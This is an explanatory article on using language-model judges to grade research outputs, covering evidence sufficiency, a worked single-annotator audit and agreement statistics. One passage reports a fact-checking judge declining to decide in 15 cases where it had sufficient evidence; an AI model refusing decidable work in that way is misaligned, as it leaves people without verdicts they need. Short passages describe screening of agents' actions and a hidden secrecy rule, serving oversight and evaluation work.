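# Language-model judges of research outputs, and how far an audit by one annotator can validate them

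## What a language-model judge is and how people check one

A language-model judge is a large language model prompted to give a verdict on a piece of work, usually against a written requirement. The work may be a chatbot's answer, a research report, a single claim with its source, or an attempt to replicate an experiment. In research, the verdict is often about sufficiency, such as whether a passage supports a claim well enough or whether a methods section has enough detail for someone else to repeat the work. To find out how often the verdicts are wrong, people commonly grade some of the same work themselves and count how often their verdicts match the model's. What that count establishes depends a good deal on how many people graded the work and what they did when they disagreed.

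Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model) in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They proposed it as a substitute for human ratings of chatbots, which were slow and expensive to collect. On MT-Bench, their set of 80 two-turn questions, GPT-4 preferred the same answer as a human expert in 85% of comparisons, excluding ties, while two human experts agreed with each other in 81%.

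The practice has since become routine. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, found 650 papers on models as judges or evaluators in one archive of language-processing research. Under its broad definition, a judge may receive an instruction, a source text, a candidate response, a reference answer or a list of requirements, and may return a score, a label, a ranking or a written assessment. The survey treats human experts as the upper bound on quality and trust, but describes models as easier to use, cheaper and faster to scale.

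### Why models do the grading

Scale has become the main reason to use language-model judges for research outputs, because careful human grading is slow. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) needed about 500 person-hours of skilled labour to label 2,458 items by hand. Each item took about twelve minutes, including two independent labels and settling disputes. The research reports in their collection averaged 7,100 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or perhaps five thousand words, and the records of coding sessions averaged 49,400 tokens.

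AI systems do a growing share of the research that needs grading. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026 to give outsiders some view of this. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from about 1% in the first months of the year. According to the Reuters story *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, carried by KSL, Claude also collaborated on more than 90% of the work but ran none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic used ratings from its own models to reach the 26% figure, so the figure itself partly depends on machine judging.

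KSL reported that about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. The company screens each action before an agent carries it out. It made more than a billion of these decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total.

People cannot read everything produced at this scale. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce. The paper describes human attention as the bottleneck and reports that staff now spend time building tools to monitor the agents' work.

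Outside evidence supports the same conclusion, but with wide uncertainty. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

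Much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica points out. A program can grade those, for instance by running a test or comparing a number, but no such program can determine whether three experiments are enough to support a general claim. That takes judgement, and research groups use a model for it because they have thousands of claims to check.

### From an item to a score

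Suppose a research group has 2,000 claims from AI agents' reports, each with the passages that the report offers as evidence. The group wants to know how many of the claims have enough evidence. Each claim with its evidence is one *item* to judge.

The judge's input is the text that the group gives it about an item, which here means the claim and the supporting passages, perhaps with the question that the report set out to answer. The choice of text limits the verdict. If the group supplies only one paragraph of a source, the judge can't take into account a crucial caveat that appears two pages later.

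A *criterion* is a single written requirement that an item meets or fails. The group might write, "The evidence provided is sufficient to support the claim as stated." A list of criteria is a *rubric*, and a rubric for a long report may contain dozens of them. A criterion is usable only if someone could decide from the available material whether the item meets it. When Peng and colleagues assembled their collection from existing rubrics, they removed about 6% of the criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify. Some were matters of taste, some combined several conditions, and some depended on missing information. For example, a requirement for the "most up-to-date" information can't be checked definitively unless it specifies a date.

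The group then writes a *prompt*, the text sent to the model. It contains the input, the criterion, instructions on how to decide, and the format for the answer. Small differences in the instructions can matter a lot. Peng and colleagues compared their default prompt with a strict version that required the criterion to be explicitly and completely satisfied. On coding sessions, the strict wording raised one model's accuracy score by 11.8 points and lowered another's by 9.2. They also tried putting several criteria into one prompt, which saves money. This made little difference on research reports, but on coding sessions every model they tested lost accuracy once a prompt held four or five criteria.

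The model's answer is the *verdict*, which in the running example is either "sufficient" or "insufficient", often with a short explanation. Zheng and colleagues describe other formats, in which the judge picks the better of two answers, scores a single answer, or receives a reference solution to compare against. Peng and colleagues chose yes-or-no verdicts because people can label those reproducibly, whereas a graded scale needs more design and more subjective calibration. However, a yes-or-no verdict gives a nearly adequate item and a hopeless one the same "insufficient".

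A judge's verdict can look reasonable and still be wrong, as in a condensed case from a coding session that Peng and colleagues describe. The assistant had hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys and never to mention that rule to the user. When the user asked it to paste a key, it refused and gave the hidden rule as its reason. The criterion asked whether the assistant had avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions in messages the user could see. The judge answered yes because the assistant had refused to reveal secrets. The human label was no because the assistant, though right to refuse, had disclosed the hidden rule in its explanation.

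Finally, the group aggregates the verdicts by counting each "sufficient" as 1 and each "insufficient" as 0 and taking the average. In the running example, the judge labels 1,400 of the 2,000 items sufficient, so the headline result is 70%. Groups that use a rubric usually first calculate the share of criteria that each report meets, sometimes giving important criteria more weight, and then average over reports. A developer may also use single verdicts without averaging them, to filter data, to raise an alarm, or as a reward signal in training another model, and then each wrong verdict has its own effect.

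### How people check the verdicts

The group can check the judge cheaply and without human annotators by running it several times on the same item to see whether the verdict changes. It can also take a majority vote over the runs, which Peng and colleagues found useful up to about three to five votes. Repeated runs can reveal inconsistent verdicts, but they cannot correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. Correcting that kind of mistake requires a judgment from outside the model.

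An *annotator* is a person who labels items, here as sufficient or insufficient. The *reference label* is the label the group scores the judge's verdict against. Many papers call it the "gold" label or the ground truth, but these names overstate its reliability. The annotator may be tired, lack the background to follow the claim, or have misread the passage, so when the verdict and the reference label differ, the judge is sometimes right.

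An *audit* is a check on a sample of the judge's items. The group should draw the sample at random, since a hand-picked set of interesting or easy cases is a poor guide to the rest. It also has to decide what the annotator sees. In *blind labelling*, the annotator labels each item without seeing the judge's verdict or anyone else's label. The alternative is an *endorsement check*, in which the annotator sees the verdict and says whether it is acceptable.

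These two procedures can give different results. In their chatbot study, Zheng and colleagues showed people GPT-4's judgement whenever it differed from the choice they had already made. People called the model's judgement reasonable in 75% of those cases, and in 34% they were willing to change their own choice. They may have noticed a real mistake or given way to a fluent explanation, and the percentages don't show which. Either way, an endorsement check would have recorded many of these disagreements as approval.

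People check judges in three main ways, which differ in what they cost.

The check that takes the least work is a *single-annotator audit*, in which one person labels a sample and the group reports how often that person and the judge agree. The labelling by Peng and colleagues works out to at most about six minutes per label. At that rate, one annotator would need about 20 hours to label 200 items and about 200 hours, or five working weeks, to label all 2,000.

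A second annotator doubles the labelling time. Both people label the same items independently, so the group can compare their labels with each other as well as with the judge's. The rate at which the two people give the same label is their *inter-annotator agreement*, which researchers often report alongside kappa, a version corrected for chance agreement. In Peng and colleagues' study, hired annotators and a separate internal group each labelled the whole collection. Their labels matched on 90.4% of items and differed on about 236, even though the hired teams had each scored above 90% on a pilot set and received further training before they began.

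The most demanding check adds *adjudication*, the re-examination of an item to settle its final label. A third person may adjudicate, or the original annotators may go back over the item together. Peng and colleagues re-examined each disputed item and settled its label on the evidence provided. They did not re-examine items on which both sets of labels agreed, which saved work but left in place any mistake that both groups had made. Because adjudication takes the most skilled time, a team with a large collection may adjudicate only a sample. The result is an *adjudicated subset*, a smaller set of items whose reference labels come from independent labelling followed by adjudication.

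### The audit in the running example

The research group with 2,000 items takes the cheapest route. It draws 200 of them at random and gives them to one annotator, who labels them blind, working from the same claims, passages and criterion as the judge. The group then lines up the two sets of answers:

| | Annotator: sufficient | Annotator: insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: sufficient** | 130 | 10 |
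| **Judge: insufficient** | 6 | 54 |

The judge and the annotator both called the evidence sufficient on 130 items and insufficient on 54. Only the judge called it sufficient on 10 items, and only the annotator did on 6. Nobody has adjudicated those 16 disagreements, and no person has labelled the other 1,800 items.

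## What it means to judge that evidence is sufficient

The research group's criterion asks whether the evidence is "sufficient to support the claim as stated", so the judge and the annotator both have to decide how much evidence that takes. Sufficiency is a relation between some evidence, a claim or question, and a threshold, which is the amount of support that counts as enough. In symbols, evidence *E* is sufficient for claim *C* at threshold *t* when

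support(*E*, *C*) ≥ *t*

Nobody can measure support exactly, so the formula only separates the parts. This is useful because two raters can disagree about any of them. One rater may misread the evidence, read the claim as stronger than the other does, or want more proof before saying yes.

### The idea in argument theory

In their 1977 textbook, *Logical Self-Defense*, the philosophers Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair proposed that the premises of a good everyday argument should be acceptable (worthy of belief), relevant to the conclusion, and sufficient to justify it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*, premises are relevant if they give the conclusion any support, and sufficient if they give it enough support to warrant accepting it. Thirty years later, in *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today*, Blair wrote that the criteria had been widely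 adopted and often criticised, and argued for keeping them in much-modified roles.

Christian Kock objected that sufficiency is all or nothing, whereas reasons can be stronger or weaker by degrees. You either have enough time to catch your plane or you don't. Blair replied in a chapter of *Rigour and Reason* (Blair and Tindale, eds., 2020) that sufficiency is vague, and that an income can be "more or less enough" for a mortgage. Some cases are still clear, since catching one fish on your first cast doesn't show that a lake is full of fish, but touching red-hot coals once is enough to show that they burn. In between, people can reasonably dispute whether the evidence is enough.

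The threshold also depends on what is at stake. Blair quotes G. C. Goddu's comparison of civil and criminal trials. A civil court requires wrongdoing to be more likely than not, while a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which most judges take to mean a probability above 80%. The same evidence can therefore be sufficient to award damages but insufficient to convict. However, Kock's objection does apply to labelling. Support comes in degrees, but the research group's raters have only two labels, so each rater has to decide how much support is enough.

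### Mention, relevance, truth and quality

Sufficiency is easy to confuse with several other properties of a report. Suppose one of the group's 2,000 claims is "The new data filter cut the model's error rate."

A report can mention a claim's subject without supporting the claim. For example, "We also tested the new filter" mentions the filter but gives no result.

Evidence can also be relevant but insufficient. A passage showing that the filter removed thousands of duplicate documents gives some reason to expect fewer errors, but it contains no error rates.

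Whether the evidence is sufficient is also a separate question from whether the claim is true. The filter may have cut the error rate even if the report contains no measurement of it. Conversely, a report may present a large, careful comparison that would convince any reasonable reader, even though someone entered the wrong numbers. Johnson and Blair would treat the wrong numbers as a failure of acceptability. The group should tell its raters whether to take the passages at face value or check them, because the two instructions can produce different labels.

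A sufficiency label applies to the evidence for one claim, not to the report as a whole. That evidence may be missing from a clear, well-organised report, or present in a messy log that contains the two error rates the claim needs.

### Sufficient for what?

Researchers use "sufficient" for at least three different tasks, and a passage can be sufficient for one but not the others. For example, the sentence "After filtering, the error rate was 5%" is enough to answer the question "What was the error rate after filtering?" It doesn't support the claim that the filter cut the error rate, because it gives no earlier rate for comparison, and it doesn't let a reader work out how the team measured the errors.

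Fact-checking researchers have long studied whether evidence supports a claim. In FEVER, a 2018 collection of claims about Wikipedia content, each claim is labeled as supported, refuted, or "not enough info". Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, treat the third label as a property of the claim and the evidence together, so it can change with the evidence even if the claim stays the same. In one of their examples, the claim is that removing a certain chemical mark makes cloning from human cells more efficient, and the evidence states that faulty reprogramming of cells can cause defects in cloned embryos. The evidence is on topic but doesn't settle whether removing the mark helps.

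Unlike FEVER's labels, the research group's two labels do not distinguish a refuted claim from a claim with no evidence. Both count as "insufficient", because evidence that clearly refutes a claim does not support it, even though it is enough for a fact-checker to reach a verdict.

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied systems that retrieve documents and then answer questions from them. They called a text sufficient if it contains enough information to give a plausible, definite answer to the question, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. A rater can apply this definition without knowing the correct answer, and a sufficient text may support a wrong one. On 115 difficult examples that people had labelled, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the human labels in 93% of cases when the prompt included one worked example, and in 87% without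 it.

A supervisor who reads an AI agent's report may want to know what the agent tried, what failed and what risks remain. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, tested how much of this the reports convey. They wrote 4,799 questions about agents' work on 37 programming tasks and gave them to a model. The model scored 92.7% when it had the full record of the work and 52.0% when it had only the agents' reports and the users' instructions.

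### The audit of 195 facts

Xu and colleagues then asked why so much information was missing. Two annotators independently examined 195 facts that the model had failed to recover fully from the reports. For each fact, they labelled whether the report mentioned it and whether the report gave enough detail to answer the question completely. They agreed on 85.6% of the mention labels and 81.5% of the sufficiency labels, with chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of about 0.63 and 0.64, respectively.

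The sample contained more of some kinds of failure than others, so Xu and colleagues weighted the results to estimate shares of all the lost information:

| | Annotator A | Annotator B |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 42.1% | 33.7% |
| Mentioned but insufficient | 55.4% | 59.2% |
| Sufficient, but the model still failed | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| Uncertain | 0% | 3.4% |

"Mentioned but insufficient" was the largest class for both annotators. Whether it makes up more than half of the lost information is less certain, since both 95% confidence intervals include 50%.

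In one example of this class, an agent working on Django, a framework for building websites, wrote two test scripts. One stood in for a database program and printed the settings it received, and the other ran the test with and without a password. The agent's report mentioned a test with a fake database program but did not identify the two scripts or explain what each did. When asked for those details, the model answered correctly in all three attempts with the full record and in none with the reports. Both annotators labelled the fact as mentioned but insufficient, a threshold that applied because the question required the scripts' names and roles. Xu and colleagues add that a supervisor may not need all these details to make an engineering decision, so one deciding whether to accept the fix might set a lower threshold.

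A language model had earlier classed 71% of the lost information as "not conveyed". In the audit, the annotators found that the reports had mentioned a substantial part of it, but in too little detail. The label therefore does not always mean that the reports left the information out.

In a follow-up with 99 facts of this kind, Xu and colleagues added text to the reports and tested three models on them. Adding another mention of the event made no detectable difference to the scores. Adding evidence from the agent's records raised scores by 18.9 percentage points more than adding a mention did. The researchers knew the correct answer when they chose that evidence, and some of it closely matched the answer's wording. Without the closest matches, the gain was still 13.8 points.

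### Agreeing on the label but not the reason

Qiu and colleagues measured agreement on a different task. They paired each of 250 scientific claims with text meant to be related to the claim but insufficient to settle it. Two annotators labelled the evidence in each pair as truly insufficient, supporting, contradicting, ambiguous or unusable. They did not see any model's answers or how the researchers had chosen the text.

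The annotators gave the same label to 236 of the 250 items (94.4%), with a kappa of 0.73, and then settled the 14 disagreements together. In the final labels, the evidence was insufficient for 223 items, supported the claim in 14 and refuted it in 13. The rule meant to select insufficient evidence had therefore failed in about one case in nine.

Agreement was much lower on why the evidence fell short. The two annotators independently called the same 215 items insufficient, but they agreed on the kind of shortfall in only 54.9% of them, with a kappa of 0.36. Most disagreements were between neighbouring kinds, such as evidence that shared only a broad topic with the claim, evidence that nearly settled it, and evidence that covered part of it. Reporting the reasons behind a judge's "insufficient" verdicts therefore requires harder labelling than only counting the verdicts.

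The type of insufficient evidence in an audit sample also matters. Qiu and colleagues trained small fact-checking models on examples in which a blank or a fixed placeholder stood in for missing evidence. In testing, the models recognised every such placeholder. But when one of them was tested on 54 human-checked items with related but insufficient evidence, it recognised none of them as insufficient. Detecting missing evidence is a different skill from judging whether the evidence provided is sufficient, so an audit sample full of empty citations would reveal little about a judge's ability to do the latter.

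### Hard cases

The definition gives a usable answer in some difficult cases and exposes a flaw in the criterion in others.

Evidence can support only part of a claim. One claim in a fact-checking collection is that the band Westlife sold more than a million video albums and made over 23.5 million sales in the UK. A passage that gives only the video figure supports half of this claim. If the criterion covers the claim "as stated", the passage is insufficient because it doesn't support the whole claim. The group could split such claims and judge each half separately. This would record that one half has support, but it would also change the number of items and therefore the headline percentage.

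*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a claim whose evidence is spread over several passages: "The founder of Acme was born in France." One passage states that Mira founded Acme, another that Mira was born in Alder, and a third that Alder is a city in France. The three passages are sufficient only together. In a long report, they could be pages apart. A judge that sees only the first two should answer "insufficient", while an annotator with the whole report should answer "sufficient", and both would be right about the evidence they had. The definition therefore works only if the group fixes *E* and gives both raters the same text.

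Joren and colleagues let raters combine facts from the text but not fill in missing links. If raters read only that Ali lives in Paris, they can't conclude which country he lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. Another sentence about him taking a train from Paris to Marseille would settle it.

Evidence can be insufficient because it lacks a single qualifier. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) removed words, phrases or whole sentences from evidence and asked people whether what remained was still enough. One claim in their data is that Richard Rutowski "heavily revised" a screenplay. If the source says only that he revised it, "heavily" has no support. The three models they tested detected important missing adverbs and similar modifiers in only 21% of cases, compared with 63% for missing dates. Those models are old and small by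 current standards, but people can easily make the same mistake, because almost every word of the claim still matches. In research reports, the qualifier may be "always" or "significantly", or a limit such as "in mice".

Adding a date to a "most up-to-date" requirement tells the rater what *C* is, but doesn't fully fix the requirement. A report that cites the June unemployment figure doesn't contain evidence that nobody published a later one. Raters would have to search for newer figures, and they might search at different times or in different places. More careful reading won't resolve this, because the fault is in the criterion. Rewriting it as "uses the official figure for June 2026" gives raters something they can check against the text.

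### Strictness

A rater's strictness is the threshold *t*, the amount of evidence the rater requires before calling it sufficient. Raters who understand the evidence and the claim in the same way can still assign different labels if they set *t* differently.

Suppose that 1,200 of the group's 2,000 items clearly have enough evidence, 400 clearly don't, and 400 are near the line. Without misreading any item, a lenient rater who passes all the borderline items would report that 80% of the claims have sufficient evidence, and a strict rater who rejects them all would report 60%. The judge could also read every item correctly and report 70%, by passing half of the borderline items.

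An overly strict judge can also look better than it is on a test made up only of items with insufficient evidence, because such a test does not measure how often the judge rejects sufficient evidence. Qiu and colleagues gave the 54 hard items with insufficient evidence to Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose language model, which correctly labelled 96% of them without further training. On a wider test set, it labelled the evidence insufficient in 45% of cases, when the true share was about 35%. After training on a balanced mixture of examples, it used that label in 34% of cases and correctly labelled 86% of the hard items. Some of its earlier success on the hard items had come from overusing the label "insufficient".

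The opposite kind of test reveals excessive caution. Pavlíček and colleagues ran a fact-checking system on 293 claims and examined 34 that it had wrongly labelled "not enough information". In 33 of them, the judge had all the evidence that the original annotators had considered sufficient to support or refute the claim. The judge declined to decide in 15 of the 33. In the other 18, it reached a definite verdict, but the system's automatic checks overturned it. One check required the judge to have rated at least one passage as agreeing with its verdict, with a confidence of 0.6 or more.

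The checks overturned some verdicts for reasons other than a high threshold. In one case, the judge correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was false, but entered "supported" as its verdict. The check detected the contradiction and replaced the verdict with "not enough information". On one of the three sets of claims, the checks lowered the system's accuracy by six points, to 65%. Writing down a threshold makes it consistent, but it may still differ from the one the annotators used.

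In the group's own audit, the judge passed 140 of the 200 items and the annotator passed 136, so overall they were about equally strict. If they had differed only in strictness, the more lenient rater would have passed everything the stricter one passed. But the judge alone passed 10 items and the annotator alone passed 6, so at least some of these 16 disagreements must have another explanation, such as a misread passage, a different reading of the claim, or a rater whose threshold shifted from item to item.

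## How agreement between a judge and a person is measured

In the research group's audit of 200 items (*N*), the judge and the annotator both passed 130 (*a*), the judge alone passed 10 (*b*), the annotator alone passed 6 (*c*), and both rejected 54 (*d*). The formulas below combine these counts in different ways, and the same audit can look excellent on one statistic and mediocre on another.

### Raw agreement and kappa

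Raw agreement is the share of items on which the two raters gave the same label:

raw agreement = (*a* + *d*) / *N* = (130 + 54) / 200 = 92%

Papers use the terms accuracy, percent agreement and exact match for the share of items on which the judge and the person give the same label. This measure is easy to understand, but two raters who both pass most items will often agree even if neither has read them carefully.

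Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is an attempt to allow for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected if each rater had handed out the same number of passes at random. In the audit, the judge passed 70% of the items and the annotator passed 68%. At random, both would pass an item 0.70 × 0.68 = 47.6% of the time and both would reject it 0.30 × 0.32 = 9.6% of the time, so they would agree on 57.2% of items. Kappa is then

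κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.92 − 0.572) / (1 − 0.572) = 0.81

The judge and the annotator achieved 34.8 of the 42.8 percentage points of agreement possible beyond chance, which gives a kappa of 0.81. A kappa of 0 means the raters agreed no more often than they would by labelling at random, and a negative kappa means they agreed less often. Real raters don't label at random, so the chance figure is only a baseline, and it depends entirely on how many items each rater passed.

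### Sensitivity, specificity and balanced accuracy

Kappa treats the two raters alike, so it would be the same if the judge and the annotator swapped places. It therefore doesn't reveal which kind of mistake the judge makes. To find that out, the group has to treat one rater as the reference, here the annotator, and look at the two classes separately:

sensitivity = *a* / (*a* + *c*) = 130 / 136 = 0.96

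specificity = *d* / (*b* + *d*) = 54 / 64 = 0.84

Sensitivity is the share of items the annotator marked sufficient that the judge passed, and specificity is the share of items the annotator marked insufficient that the judge rejected. The judge passed 10 of the 64 claims that the annotator found unsupported, or about one in six. This error rate matters more than the 92% to a group that wants to catch unsupported claims.

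Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, (0.96 + 0.84) / 2 = 0.90. It gives both classes equal weight, however many items each contains. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing between judges whose verdicts will go into a comparison of AI models. Their argument starts from what a judge does to a pass rate. If a share *x* of the claims really have sufficient evidence, the judge will pass a share

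*y* = sensitivity × *x* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *x*)

When the group compares two AI agents, the judge will report the difference between their true shares multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a quantity called Youden's *J*. In the audit, *J* is 0.80, so a true difference of 10 points would appear as 8. Balanced accuracy is (*J* + 1) / 2, so the judge with the highest balanced accuracy also shrinks real differences the least. These results assume that the judge has the same error rates on both agents' work. Collot and colleagues warn that the rates may differ, because judges sometimes favour outputs from their own model family.

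They also object to kappa for this purpose, arguing that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the true labels are known. The argument is good when the test set is carefully built, but the group has only one person's labels, some of which may be wrong. If the group took the judge as the reference instead, the annotator would have a sensitivity of 0.93 and a specificity of 0.90, and the four counts give no reason to prefer either reference. The 0.96 and 0.84 describe the judge against this annotator, and its true error rates may be different.

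### Why the balance of the classes matters

The two audits below each cover 200 items, and in each the judge and the annotator disagree on 20.

| | Both raters pass 90% of items | Both raters pass 50% of items |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 170 | 90 |
| Only the judge passes | 10 | 10 |
| Only the annotator passes | 10 | 10 |
| Both reject | 10 | 90 |
| **Raw agreement** | 90% | 90% |
| **Agreement expected by chance** | 82% | 50% |
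| **Kappa** | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| **Sensitivity** | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| **Specificity** | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| **Balanced accuracy** | 0.72 | 0.90 |

Raw agreement is 90% in both audits, but the judge catches only half of the insufficient items in the first audit and 90% of them in the second. A judge that passed every item without reading it would also reach 90% agreement in the first audit, with a kappa and specificity of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

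Relying on accuracy alone can lead a team to choose the wrong judge. Collot and colleagues describe two judges that checked 1,000 responses for policy violations, of which 83 were violations. Judge A was 85% accurate and Judge B was 90% accurate. But Judge B missed 36 of the violations and Judge A missed only 20, so Judge A had the higher balanced accuracy, at 0.81 against 0.75. Judge A also raised nearly twice as many false alarms, 133 against 69. If each false alarm takes an hour of an expert's time, the team might still prefer Judge B, which is why Collot and colleagues advise looking at the separate error rates as well.

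Kappa signals a problem in the first audit, but it can also change when the judge's error rates don't. If the group's judge kept its sensitivity of 0.96 and specificity of 0.84 but was applied to a collection in which 90% of the claims had sufficient evidence, raw agreement would rise from 92% to about 94%, while kappa would fall from 0.81 to 0.72. Comparing kappas from two audits is therefore misleading unless the class balance is similar in both. Balanced accuracy doesn't have this problem, though it still depends on how hard the items are.

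### Other coefficients in published audits

Many judges give scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. On a scale of high, medium and low, ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between "high" and "low" as no worse than one between "high" and "medium". *Weighted kappa* weights each disagreement by its size. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to the weighted disagreement expected by chance. With linear weights, a gap of two steps counts twice as much as a gap of one, and with quadratic weights it counts four times as much. With only two labels, weighted and ordinary kappa are the same.

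*Krippendorff's alpha* is also 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but it works with any number of raters and with items that some raters skipped. For two raters and two labels, it is usually very close to kappa. In the group's audit, both are 0.81.

The statistician Kilem Gwet designed *Gwet's AC1* for cases in which raters agree often but kappa is low, known as the kappa paradox. AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement as 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average of the two raters' pass rates. This estimate never exceeds 50%, whereas kappa's can approach 100% if both raters put nearly all the items in the same class.

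*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-wrote, compared the two measures on psychiatric diagnoses. One pair of clinicians agreed on 17 of 19 patients (89%) about antisocial personality disorder, where kappa was 0.44 and AC1 was 0.87. The paper recommends AC1 because it stays close to the percentage agreement. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec et al., 2017) also argues for AC1, using three evaluators' quality ratings of 57 randomised trials as an example.

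However, AC1's closeness to the percentage agreement can mislead when the classes are uneven. The two clinicians each diagnosed the disorder in two patients, but only one patient received the diagnosis from both. If the purpose is to find people with the disorder, the low kappa is a fair warning. It is also a fair warning about the judge that catches half of the insufficient items, which has a kappa of 0.44 but an AC1 of 0.88. When the classes are even, AC1 is lower, at 0.80, although the judge is far better at catching insufficient items. An audit that reports a high AC1 on very uneven classes should therefore report specificity too.

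### "Substantial" agreement

Papers often translate kappa into words. The most common scheme comes from a 1977 paper by the statisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch, but Wongpakaran and colleagues set it beside two others:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman | Fleiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| 0.50 | Moderate | Moderate | Intermediate to good |
| 0.70 | Substantial | Good | Intermediate to good |
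| 0.78 | Substantial | Good | Excellent |
| 0.85 | Almost perfect | Very good | Excellent |

Landis and Koch gave no evidence for their kappa cut-offs, and people who use them often know this. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how surgeons classify broken shoulders, calls the cut-offs arbitrary but uses them because orthopaedic researchers recognise them. The cut-offs also don't transfer to other coefficients. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying them to AC1, whose values aren't comparable with kappa's.

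The group's kappa of 0.81 just reaches the range labelled "almost perfect". If the judge and the annotator had disagreed on one more of the 200 items, kappa would have been 0.80, which is labelled "substantial", though the difference has no practical importance.

Some procedures nevertheless use a band as a pass mark. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) requires a weighted kappa of at least 0.61, the bottom of the "substantial" band, before a judge's scores can inform decisions. The sensible aim is for the judge to agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another, but expert agreement varies with the task. The two annotators in Qiu and colleagues' study reached 0.73 on the label for each piece of evidence and only 0.36 on why it fell short. A fixed mark of 0.61 would be too low for the first task and too high for the second.

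Agreement in a high band can also hide an error that matters for the conclusion. Arawjo (2026, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*) had six models score 860 essays by students learning English and averaged their scores. On a random sample of 30 essays from each of four topics, the average agreed with trained human raters at an overall weighted kappa of 0.66. The models' scores differed clearly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human raters' scores for all 860 essays did not (p = 0.47). The models had overrated essays on one topic, "Being busy", and slightly underrated those on another.

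Arawjo also simulated biased judges that give yes-or-no verdicts. One such judge had a kappa of 0.81, the same as in the group's audit, and led to a false finding of a difference in about 37% of simulated studies, compared with the accepted rate of 5%. Because these judges were built to be biased, the 37% rate doesn't predict how a typical judge would perform, but it shows that a kappa of 0.81 does not rule out such a bias. If the group wants to compare two agents' reports, it should check the judge's errors on each agent separately.

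### How precise an audit of 200 items is

Another random draw of 200 items would have given slightly different counts. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If the group repeated the audit many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the figure it would have got by having the same annotator label all 2,000 items.

The textbook 95% confidence interval for a percentage is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Using simulated data, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that this method overstates the precision of small samples. With 100 items, the intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The method fails when a judge makes no mistakes in the sample, because the interval then has zero width. If a judge correctly rejected 20 out of 20 insufficient items, the interval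 would run from 100% to 100%, even though the judge could still make mistakes on other items.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, and Arawjo's simulations also favour Wilson for yes-or-no data. For an observed share *p* of *n* items, with *z* = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

For the judge with 20 correct rejections out of 20, this gives about 84% to 100%. For the group's audit, it gives:

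| | Count | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 184 of 200 | 92% | 87% to 95% |
| Sensitivity | 130 of 136 | 96% | 91% to 98% |
| Specificity | 54 of 64 | 84% | 74% to 91% |

Specificity has the widest interval because it is estimated from only 64 items. The judge may be missing anywhere from about one in eleven insufficient claims to more than one in four. Halving the width would require about four times as many insufficient items, which means labelling roughly 800 claims drawn at random. In the earlier example with very uneven classes, specificity is estimated from 20 items, and the interval runs from 30% to 70%.

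The interval for kappa needs a different formula. The usual large-sample formula for kappa gives an interval of about 0.73 to 0.90 for the group's audit, so kappa could fall in either of Landis and Koch's top two bands.

These calculations assume that the items are independent. If the 200 claims came from only 25 reports, they might not be, because one error about a report could lead the judge to mislabel several of its claims. The real uncertainty would then be larger. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard adjustment for such clusters was also unreliable in small samples, and they prefer a Bayesian model that includes the clusters. Neither kind of interval accounts for the annotator's mistakes. Labelling more items only makes the estimate of agreement with that one person more precise.

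### Agreement, consistency and bias across 21 judges

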